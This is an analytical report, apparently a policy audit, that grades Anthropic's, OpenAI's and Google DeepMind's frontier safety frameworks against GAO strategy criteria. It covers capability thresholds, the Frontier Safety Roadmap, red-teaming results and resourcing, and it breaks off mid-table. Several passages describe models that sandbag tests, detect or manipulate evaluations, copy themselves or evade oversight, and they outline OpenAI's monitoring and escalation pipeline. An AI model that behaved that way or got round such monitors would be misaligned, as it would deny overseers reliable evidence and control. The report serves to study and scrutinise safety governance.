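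According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories and its new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk, and warned that the company's list of changes was incomplete.

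Measurability is the test most open to objection, because how easily a company can measure a danger has little to do with how severe it is. If a company tracks only the risks it can measure well, it leaves out the least understood ones, which may most need attention. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons supports this objection, since its stated reasons include the difficulty of studying them, even though their capacity for harm is well established. The fifth test similarly tends to exclude slow harms. A gradual loss of trust in elections, for instance, would not be instantaneous, and people could argue for years about whether it was reversible.

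OpenAI can reasonably reply that its policy depends on thresholds, which are of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached them. Risks that don't meet the criteria for the main list can also stay under research and still have some influence. For example, if a model has reached the High level in any tracked area, an ability to act for long periods without human direction triggers a report on safeguards against misalignment. Still, the company could have kept a risk on the main list while admitting that it lacked a good test for it.

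Google DeepMind includes manipulation in its framework, although it calls the research "nascent" and the threshold "exploratory". It chooses risks by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It draws on its own experts, internal lists of risks and outside research. Unlike OpenAI, it does not publish the tests that a rejected risk failed, so outsiders cannot tell what it considered and left out. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's internal judgment.

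Anthropic's policy gives no criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, but each Risk Report must explain how the company chose them. Ease of measurement also influences its choices. Anthropic tests only AI research among the fields in that threshold, and one reason it gives is that AI research is "more tractable to assess".

OpenAI restored manipulation to its published list in May 2026 through the governance framework, where it describes its approach as exploratory and sets no risk levels for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible because an influence campaign depends on many messages reaching many people.

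### Weak evidence and unknowns

The third element of problem definition is candor about the data. An AI company's evidence has an unusual weakness because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

Anthropic is the most direct about this. It writes that it cannot guarantee meeting its own standard for misaligned systems, because AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". It advises developers whose models could automate research to consider the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect", since AI systems might have produced or altered it. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research several times and calls it "difficult to operationalize". It concedes that it will often know too little about competitors to tell whether the promises it has tied to their behavior apply.

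OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for cases where a model's performance in a test differs significantly from its performance in real use, which makes the test unreliable. The company plans to respond by finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or, failing that, by assuming a cautiously high estimate of it. It used to judge safeguards by rerunning its tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards in place, but now calls that approach "flawed". In the governance framework, OpenAI describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory.

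OpenAI was less accurate in predicting when its documents would go out of date. In 2025 it expected to update its main policy before any of its models reached Critical capability. It placed Astra at that level two weeks after announcing the rewrite, and there is no sign that it had published a new version by then.

Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It does not expect outsiders to work much harder than Google at automating AI research, so it may also assess that risk using evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work. The framework has a tracked level for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight. Google DeepMind does not add that such a model might also spoil the tests meant to detect it.

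All three companies cover this element, and they do so more frankly than most of the government strategies that GAO graded in 2004. Yim found that few of those strategies discussed the difficulty of collecting intelligence on terrorists.

### Likelihood and severity

GAO's remaining element is a risk assessment that covers threats and vulnerabilities. For an AI model, a full assessment would identify who might cause harm, what they could do with the model's help and which protections might fail. It would then estimate how likely the harm is and how many people would suffer.

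The companies publish parts of this. Anthropic describes threats the most specifically. For novel weapons, it considers a program with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top universities. OpenAI describes vulnerabilities in the most detail. An appendix covers ways around its safeguards, such as tricking a model into answering requests it would normally refuse or opening new accounts after a ban, and suggests ways to check how well the safeguards work. OpenAI also notes that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

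Google DeepMind publishes shorter judgments. It thinks the groups that would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to pose a major threat of theft. It also considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against employees who might misuse a model for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Anthropic worries more about insiders, at least for more capable models. For models that could automate research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to restrict even a company's chief executive.

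None of the policies includes a probability. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four risks in its governance framework (all but manipulation), but it does not publish the figures. Its main policy gives a rough idea of severity in one case, a new pathogen that could kill millions of people.

Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse seem to require such figures, because they refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people has an expected harm of 100 deaths. On that reading, the company needs to estimate both size and probability to apply its thresholds. The framework contains neither estimate. It also does not define "severe", so an outsider could not apply the thresholds even with the estimates.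 Anthropic requires each Risk Report to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, but it does not require numbers.

When a company calls a risk acceptable, a reader cannot currently tell whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Even a wide probability range would be useful, although any figure for an event that has never happened would be partly guesswork, and people might take it too seriously.

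### Grades

| Company | Purpose, scope and methodology | Problem definition and risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Addressed | Addressed |
| OpenAI | Addressed | Addressed |
| Google DeepMind | Partially addressed | Addressed |

On the first characteristic, Google DeepMind covers five of the seven elements. It misses the top grade because it does not explain what prompted its framework or who produced it. A more generous auditor might accept its mention of governance bodies as an account of how it produced the framework, but would still give it the middle grade because it does not explain what prompted the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI cover all seven elements. They are weakest at explaining how they wrote their policies, and an auditor who wanted a list of drafters and outside advisers would lower both to the middle grade.

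On the second characteristic, the risk assessment element was the closest judgment for all three companies. Anthropic gets credit because its policy specifies what each Risk Report must analyze, assigns internal experts to write it, and requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve it. OpenAI gets credit for its threat models and for requiring a report, reviewed by the Safety Advisory Group, on the remaining risk. Google DeepMind passes narrowly because its published judgments about thieves and insiders cover both threats and vulnerabilities. Its plans for future assessments would not be enough by themselves, because it does not identify who will carry out those assessments.

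The three companies get these top grades only because GAO's 2004 rule is lenient. If the element required published estimates of likelihood and severity, all three would drop to "partially addressed".

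## Goals, milestones and performance measures

GAO's third characteristic covers what a strategy should achieve and how to tell whether it is working. The White House's cybersecurity strategy missed the top grade here because it had deadlines but no outcome measures, and the three AI companies have a similar gap. They have thought hard about how to measure what their models can do, but have published much less about how to measure whether their safeguards work.

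### Measures that trigger action and measures of results

Under a safety policy, a company has to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. The policy also needs measures of how well those safeguards work, such as how often people get past them, because the thresholds don't measure this.

All three companies define their capability thresholds mostly in words. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help with biological weapons, and whether it can find ways into "many" well-defended systems. Where numbers appear, they often just set a baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to the tools of 2021, and its help with research to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold for novel weapons at a model that can stand in for specialists who number perhaps in the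 hundreds worldwide, and uses a team with only the AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

None of the thresholds has a date, which is reasonable because no company can schedule when a model will become dangerous. But a company can decide when to finish its safeguards and how good they have to be, and the documents give little detail on either. Anthropic requires each Risk Report to discuss how effective its safeguards are but sets no level they must reach. OpenAI suggests ways to test safeguards in an appendix that it labels "illustrative". Google DeepMind recommends security levels from RAND's scale, a real standard that outsiders can look up, though these levels don't measure how many intrusions succeed.

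### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has worked out its threshold for automated AI research in more detail than its other thresholds, and has had to keep revising it. The company worries that if AI speeds up AI research, every other dangerous ability could arrive before anyone is prepared for it.

Under version 3.4, meeting either of two tests is enough. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a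 substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Double" here means fitting two years of progress into one, and because progress in AI multiplies, this squares the yearly growth factor. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms also become three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup" (3 × 3), equivalent to using nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Two such years in one would give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), rather than 18-fold.

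This makes the test more demanding than it sounds. Data centers take time to build however capable the models are, so computing power might still only triple. Algorithms would then have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement, which is three years' worth at the old rate. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for accelerating AI progress twice since the February 2026 rewrite. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research group GovAI, that this replaced two older thresholds. The lower of the two was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised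 that at that point it would make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, but it dropped the promise along with the threshold.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wanted another trigger below the new one. He quoted estimates from two AI models that the systems of the time would speed up progress by between 9% and 30%, and suspected the true figure was higher. That still leaves a wide range, up to a speedup of 100%, in which AI could change the pace of research considerably without setting off a trigger. Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible", but version 3.4 still has none.

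Anthropic revised the wording in April, in version 3.1, after readers pointed out that the February version could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it meant progress, and added the replacement test and the footnote's arithmetic. It also dropped the fixed period of 2018 to 2024 and instead compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI.

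Under that comparison, the April version might count the threshold as met even if progress had not sped up. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools kept it steady, it would be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. In July, Anthropic ruled this case out by adding the comparison with the fastest past rate. It explained that the threshold should capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, and a steady pace is poor evidence of that. It also tightened the condition on the trend, which must now be one that "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, rather than one that "could".

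Both July changes make the threshold harder to reach. An auditor would ask why a company raised a threshold as it got closer to reaching it, but Anthropic's stated reason is good. The new comparison is also easier to check, because a company can measure its past rate of progress but can only estimate the rate it would have achieved without AI. Because of the changes, Anthropic was answering slightly different questions when it judged its models against this threshold in the spring and in August, so the two judgments are not fully comparable.

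### Declaring the threshold met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the report accompanying its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible. The declaration concerns the company's future research, while the earlier statement covers only Mythos 5.2.

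In its first filing, on October 26, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had happened in the past. Its August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, although METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report.

There is a strong case for acting on expectations. By the time test results show that progress has sped up, the company has already done the research that produced the faster models, so safeguards that depend on those results come late. But outsiders can check an observation against data, whereas they can check a forecast only if the company discloses it. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement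 in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. Anyone relying on the policy documents would have missed that the company had reached its most consequential threshold, although Anthropic did say that further reports would follow.

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's older policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Since February, a declaration has had lighter consequences for the company, and it made this one within nine months. That fits their argument, though a single case proves little. A threshold that a company can cross with few consequences also gives the public less protection.

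### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI has two levels for the same risk. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI's "leading indicator" of this is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The "lagging indicator" is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its model o1 to its model o3 in four weeks.

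OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold speedup, while Anthropic's requires a doubling. The two companies measure progress differently, but the footnote's example illustrates the gap. At 9-fold growth per year, fitting five years of progress into one would mean roughly 59,000-fold growth (9⁵), compared with 81-fold (9²) for Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI could progress at three times its 2024 pace and still fall short of Critical on this measure. It would probably have passed High long before, since a good assistant for every researcher is much less demanding than anything in Anthropic's current threshold.

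The labels "leading" and "lagging" are useful because they show that OpenAI has considered when each sign would appear. A company that waited for the lagging sign, several months of progress at five times the earlier pace, would learn of the danger only after it had occurred. The leading sign, a superhuman agent, should appear earlier, but OpenAI does not say how it would recognize one.

Google DeepMind's threshold for full automation resembles Anthropic's replacement test. Google DeepMind also uses alert levels and tracked levels to give advance warning. These levels don't measure how well a safeguard works, but a company that expects its tests to be imprecise is wise to leave a margin for error.

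### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has published a list of dated safety goals. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), last revised on October 19, sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company hopes the list will work as a "forcing function" that gets departments with other priorities to cooperate. In its policy, Anthropic describes the goals as public but "not hard commitments". Readers can follow each goal through the Roadmap and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive of goals the company has finished or dropped.

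| Goal | Deadline | Test of success | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Begin one to three projects and set further goals for them | Achieved, April 2 |
| Principles for data retention | April 1, 2026 | Write an internal report, then set a new goal or announce that there will be none | Report finished March 29; no new goal |
| Moonshot projects, next stage | May 15 and September 30, 2026; later September 30 for both | List what a highly isolated research environment needs and what it would cost; build a prototype that verifies where a model's outputs come from | "Broadly achieved" |
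| Roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Publish policy proposals | Achieved as of July 8 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Keep the published principles for the model current, check training data against them and assess the model's behavior | Partly done; retired October 19 |
| World-class internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Find ways around safeguards at least as well as all outside bounty hunters together | Achieved October 6 |
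| Proposal on embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Publish it | Open |
| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | Investigate misuse effectively with little or no human involvement | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | January 1, 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems | Open |
| Framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Publish a proposal or explain why not | Open |
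| "Leveling up" security | July 1, 2027 | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements | Open |

The two goals that Anthropic reported achieving in April are output goals. The moonshots goal required it only to choose some ambitious security projects and start them, and the data retention goal required it to write a report. Anthropic lets many customers use its models without keeping their data, which protects privacy but makes misuse harder to detect, and it wanted better principles for deciding who gets this option. Five weeks after finishing the report, it decided against a follow-up goal, saying that it was already working on data retention for certain future models and that its internal processes would move the work forward. The report may well have been valuable, but the public learned only that it existed and cannot tell whether Anthropic now detects more misuse.

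Anthropic's account of the later moonshot work is more informative and reports more mixed results. In May, Anthropic (2026) postponed the study of an isolated research environment by four and a half months to put its resources into general security, and acknowledged doubts that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of the environment but had not focused on the physical security meant to accompany them. Describing this goal as "broadly achieved" is generous. The prototype for verifying outputs went better. It checks that outputs come from a particular set of model weights, so that an intruder could not swap in an altered model undetected. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal traffic of this kind, and found one rare, harmless fault through the signatures.

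The goal for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, has the best test on the list. Anthropic wanted to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who compete for its bounties. It built an automated system and compared the results with those from the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

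This is an impressive result, and Anthropic reached it almost three months early after expressing only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. As a measure of safety, it is limited because Anthropic both designed and judged the comparison. Comparing only the best attack in each pairing also leaves open whether the outsiders as a group found a wider variety of routes. Most importantly, the test measures how good Anthropic is at finding holes, not how many remain. Its system beat the best human attack 23 times out of 24, which suggests that there were still plenty of holes to find.

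The goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, came closest to stating an outcome. Anthropic wrote that in the long run it wanted serious violations in real use to be rare, or to require an explicit jailbreak. It gave no figure for "rare" and did not make this part of the test for October. It met several parts of the goal but tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That can be a sensible reason to drop a check, but Anthropic had designed this one to catch problems that Claude itself could detect, so it may have found nothing new partly because Claude missed some problems.

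Anthropic then retired the whole goal while it considers what would be more effective. It still plans to keep the published Constitution in line with the version it uses in training. Apart from that plan, alignment, one of the Roadmap's four areas, has had no goal since October 19. The company has said it will strive not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. Its explanation doesn't suggest that it did so here, but only insiders can tell for sure.

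The general security goal is the hardest of the open goals for outsiders to check. A "strong majority" could mean 60% of the list or 90%, and the missing items might be the ones that matter. Anthropic writes in the same passage that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", so a majority is an odd target. The goal on the pace of AI development is easier to check but also easier to meet, since Anthropic could meet it by explaining why it decided against a proposal.

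The deadlines are also poorly matched to the threshold for automated research. In the Roadmap, Anthropic thought such automation plausible "as soon as early 2027", by which time it expected to have met most of its goals. In November, it declared the threshold met. By its last published update, it had not finished the "eyes on everything" monitoring that the policy calls for at that threshold. Anthropic made the declaration in anticipation of future models, so it may still have time to finish. But when deadlines are calendar dates, a danger can arrive before the safeguards are due.

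OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no known equivalent of the Roadmap. The closest is OpenAI's description of its High level for self-improvement, where it writes that by then it will need "significant progress" on the safety research and security that the Critical level would require. Tying the work to a capability avoids the problem with calendar dates, but OpenAI does not define "significant", so it would be hard to show that it had fallen short. For the risks it studies but does not track, OpenAI plans to develop better tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible", again without deadlines.

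### An outcome measure for jailbreaks

A small change would bring the red-teaming goal closer to an outcome measure. A company could measure the share of serious jailbreaks that its own staff and tools find before outside bounty hunters do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that in six months Anthropic's team finds 30 serious jailbreaks and outsiders find 20, with 12 found by both. That makes 38 different jailbreaks. If the company found 27 of them first, its share of first discoveries is 71%. It could set a target of 85% by the end of 2027 and report the result in each Risk Report.

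The same data would give a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks nobody has found. The company's team found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the jailbreaks that exist, its own 30 imply a total of 50. The two groups found 38 between them, which leaves 12 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that the two groups search independently. Both will probably find the easy jailbreaks first, so the true number of undiscovered ones is likely to be higher. Still, a fall in this estimate from 12 to 4 would be better evidence of progress than finishing a tool.

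A company could game the share, for instance by cutting its rewards so that fewer outsiders look. To prevent this, it would have to keep the rewards steady and decide in advance what "serious" means. Preferably, someone outside the company would classify the results. The measure also doesn't capture the final outcome, which is that nobody uses the model to build a weapon. No company can count attacks that didn't happen, but the number of open routes to an attack is much more closely related to that outcome than the number of tests the company ran.

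### Whether the science is ready

White House cyber officials told GAO that nobody yet knew how to measure outcomes in their field. AI companies could make the same argument with at least as much justification, because the science of testing AI models is young. A poorly chosen numerical target can also do harm. Anthropic's first policy required full testing every three months, and the company found that its teams were sacrificing quality to keep up that pace. In October 2024 it relaxed the interval to six months or a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It also dropped a required sixfold safety margin between its current models and a threshold, because the science was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large the margin should be.

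But the old numbers made even small failures easier to identify. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these failures posed minimal risk, but it could find them only because the policy set specific requirements. Much of the current policy relies instead on the company making "a strong argument" for safety. thezvi objects that the company then decides for itself whether its argument is strong, and a failure to meet that standard would indeed be harder to identify than a missed deadline.

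The objection that the science is immature also applies much more to some measures than to others. Predicting when AI will double the pace of research is very hard, as three versions of one threshold suggest. Counting successful jailbreaks, or timing how long detection takes, is routine by comparison. The best evidence is Anthropic's red-teaming goal. The company called it a research problem whose progress would be hard to predict, but it had a numerical result in under eight months.

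GAO doesn't expect perfect measures. One of its elements is a statement of the indicators' limits, and it asked the cyber director's office to develop outcome measures only where feasible. All three companies do well on limits, because they are frank about the weaknesses of their tests, but they do worse on plans for improvement. Anthropic hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time and has promised to publish more of its thinking about alignment goals, but it has set no date for either. A commitment to publish, by a given month, one measure of how well a safeguard works would be more useful than further discussion of how difficult the subject is.

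### A shared yardstick

A proposal from OpenAI's leaders shows what a shared numerical trigger might look like. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

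To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word that came next. They average the logarithms of those probabilities, reverse the sign, and take the exponential. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing at random among ten words. A better model has a lower score. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and different companies can run it on the same text.

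Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The worry makes sense because a model can become far better at carrying out a cyberattack without getting better at guessing the next word of a novel, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

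Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. But the proposal does address a real weakness, because nobody can currently compare Anthropic's doubling with OpenAI's fivefold speedup. Perplexity would still be a measure for triggering action, and a company could report it precisely without revealing anything about its safeguards. Neither the proposal nor the reply belongs to a document set, so they do not affect the grades.

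### Grades

| Company | Grade | Elements covered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partially addressed | 6 of 7 | Outcome measures |
| OpenAI | Partially addressed | 5 of 7 | Dated milestones and outcome measures; a process for reporting progress |
| Google DeepMind | Partially addressed | 5 of 7 | Dated milestones and outcome measures; a process for reporting progress |

All three companies describe the end result they want, break it down by type of risk, list activities and admit the limits of their measures. They also get credit for specific performance measures: Anthropic for its red-teaming test, OpenAI for the checks in its appendix and Google DeepMind for its security levels. This is lenient for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the 2004 rule excuses a lack of detail.

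Anthropic is well ahead on reporting. It records each change to the Roadmap with a date and usually a reason, including its correction of a mistyped deadline in July, and every Risk Report must cover any goals the company failed to meet. OpenAI and Google DeepMind report on their models, but neither has a process for reporting whether its safety work is on schedule, because neither has published a schedule. OpenAI's periodic reviews of the risks it is still studying come close to such a process, but giving credit for them would not change its grade.

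The closest grading decision concerned the element Anthropic was missing. An auditor could treat the red-teaming result as an outcome measure and raise the company to "addressed". This report gives a lower grade because the result shows how well Anthropic attacks its own safeguards, not whether they have become harder to get past, and because Anthropic has since removed the goal. None of the goals now on the Roadmap has a target for results. GAO limited the cybersecurity strategy to the middle grade for the same omission.

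## Money, staff and computing power

GAO's fourth characteristic covers what a strategy will cost and how people and money will be divided between tasks. The White House's cybersecurity strategy got a middle grade here because officials declined to estimate costs. Likewise, no known passage in the three AI companies' documents gives a budget, a staff number or a share of computing power for safety work.

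### What the documents contain

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". The policy does not specify how much would be sufficient, or whether the officer can take staff or chips from another department. Anthropic also promises to "resource and complete" ambitious security projects as part of its plan for automated AI research, again without stating an amount.

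The one number in an early version of the policy was the 1% of compute it set aside for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement that testers match the effort the company would expect from an attacker, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. That is a fair reason, since a skilled team may get more out of a model with a few chips than a careless team with many. But an auditor could have checked the 1% against computing records, and would now have to rely on opinion to judge how much effort an attacker would make.

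The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets deadlines but assigns no resources to meeting them. It comes closest to a cost estimate for the highly isolated research environment, for which Anthropic promised a "preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" by September 30. In October the company reported that it had listed the controls it would need and had run work in prototypes to find out how much they would reduce productivity, but it did not publish the result. Employees may know more, because all full-time staff can see an unredacted Roadmap.

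Google DeepMind weighs stronger security against slower innovation but does not estimate how large either would be. OpenAI's main policy directs attention to the most severe risks, which is a principle for setting priorities rather than a budget.

The companies make firmer commitments about time. OpenAI's policy requires it to hold back a model until adequate safeguards are ready, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses its automated research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It makes a similar promise for cases where all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Delay may be the most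 expensive safeguard, but the companies promise it without estimating its cost.

Anthropic promises that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower "effort or cost", it will make a significant effort to match it. Neither company publishes what its safeguards cost, so outsiders can't tell when this promise applies, and Anthropic may often have to guess too.

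### What is known from other sources

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's stock market filings that it had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. It had also signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. None of these totals separates safety from other work.

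A lack of cash is unlikely to be holding back Anthropic's safety work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's funds at $131 billion. Chips, experienced staff and time are probably scarcer. In May, Anthropic postponed the study of an isolated environment because it wanted the same resources for general security.

Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which a company selling shares has an obvious reason to do. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the responsible development of AI. This legally allows directors to spend money on safety even if it will never earn a return, but it doesn't set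 a minimum amount.

Google DeepMind's costs are even harder to isolate, because its parent company, Alphabet, combines the cost of developing general AI models with other shared costs in its accounts.

Figures for safety staff are old and incomplete. In August 2024, former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and that only about 16 remained. That count omits people who build classifiers, investigate misuse or protect the model's weights, and it is too old to describe the company now.

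The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, none of which is named for spending, staffing or computing power. Staffing can still influence the grades, since the index faults Elon Musk's company xAI for having no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The index also includes a nine-question survey on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

OpenAI's August article on pacing its research gives the most useful recent figure. It estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though this varies a good deal between tasks. The article also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security rules. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. The article is outside the document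 set, so it can't raise OpenAI's grade, but it shows that a company can publish a rough figure for a safeguard that uses a lot of computing power within weeks of introducing it.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a much larger numerical promise in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and pledged the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the same period.

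The pledge was smaller than it sounded because "secured to date" fixed the total at its July 2023 level. The promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips. If that computing power grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2%. OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the chips over the four years, so it could have supplied them steadily or provided very little until the last year.

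Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

That summer a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge. The company replied in August that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the pledge had always been for safety work across the whole company rather than one team. This version is more generous in one way, because it no longer refers to the chips OpenAI had in 2023. But the original announcement was about a specific research problem, and "safety" can include much ordinary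 product work, such as teaching a chatbot to refuse abusive requests.

OpenAI is not known to have published any accounts that would show whether it kept either version. The original four years run until July 2027, so the company could argue that it still has time. There is fairly strong evidence that the Superalignment team was short of chips, since one of the team's leaders complained about it publicly. It is unknown whether OpenAI as a whole spends 20% on safety, and the answer would depend heavily on who did the counting.

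### What an auditor would ask for

An auditor who read the 2023 pledge before OpenAI published it would have asked what total the 20% applied to, which work counted, when the team would get the chips and who would report on it. The answers would have fit on a page and made the later dispute much easier to resolve.

An auditor of the current policies would probably begin with the few safeguards likely to require the most resources. Each needs a rough estimate of staff, computing power and delay, and confirmation that somebody has approved all three. The auditor would then compare the plan with what the team received, since an approved budget is of little help if the chips go to another department.

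The documents also need a rule for deciding which work gets scarce resources first. OpenAI's August article gives an example. Much of the company's research on Astra had to stop until staff could move it to more secure systems, and the company decided to move safety and alignment work first. A sentence setting out such a clear priority in the Preparedness Framework would count towards the grade.

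### An estimate for monitoring internal AI development

Anthropic, for example, gives no cost for its "eyes on everything" goal, which calls for central records of AI development and for AI to search them. OpenAI's description of its own monitoring offers a starting point for estimating one.

At OpenAI, simple detectors check every token, or fragment of text, that a monitored model produces. They pass suspicious activity to AI investigators that use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

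Suppose a company wants one person from each of those three teams on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so one position takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for vacations and illness. Three positions need about 15 people. Connecting the monitoring to every research system and keeping it working might take another 15 to 45 engineers.

Apart from OpenAI's 20%, the numbers in this table are illustrative:

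| First-year cost | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
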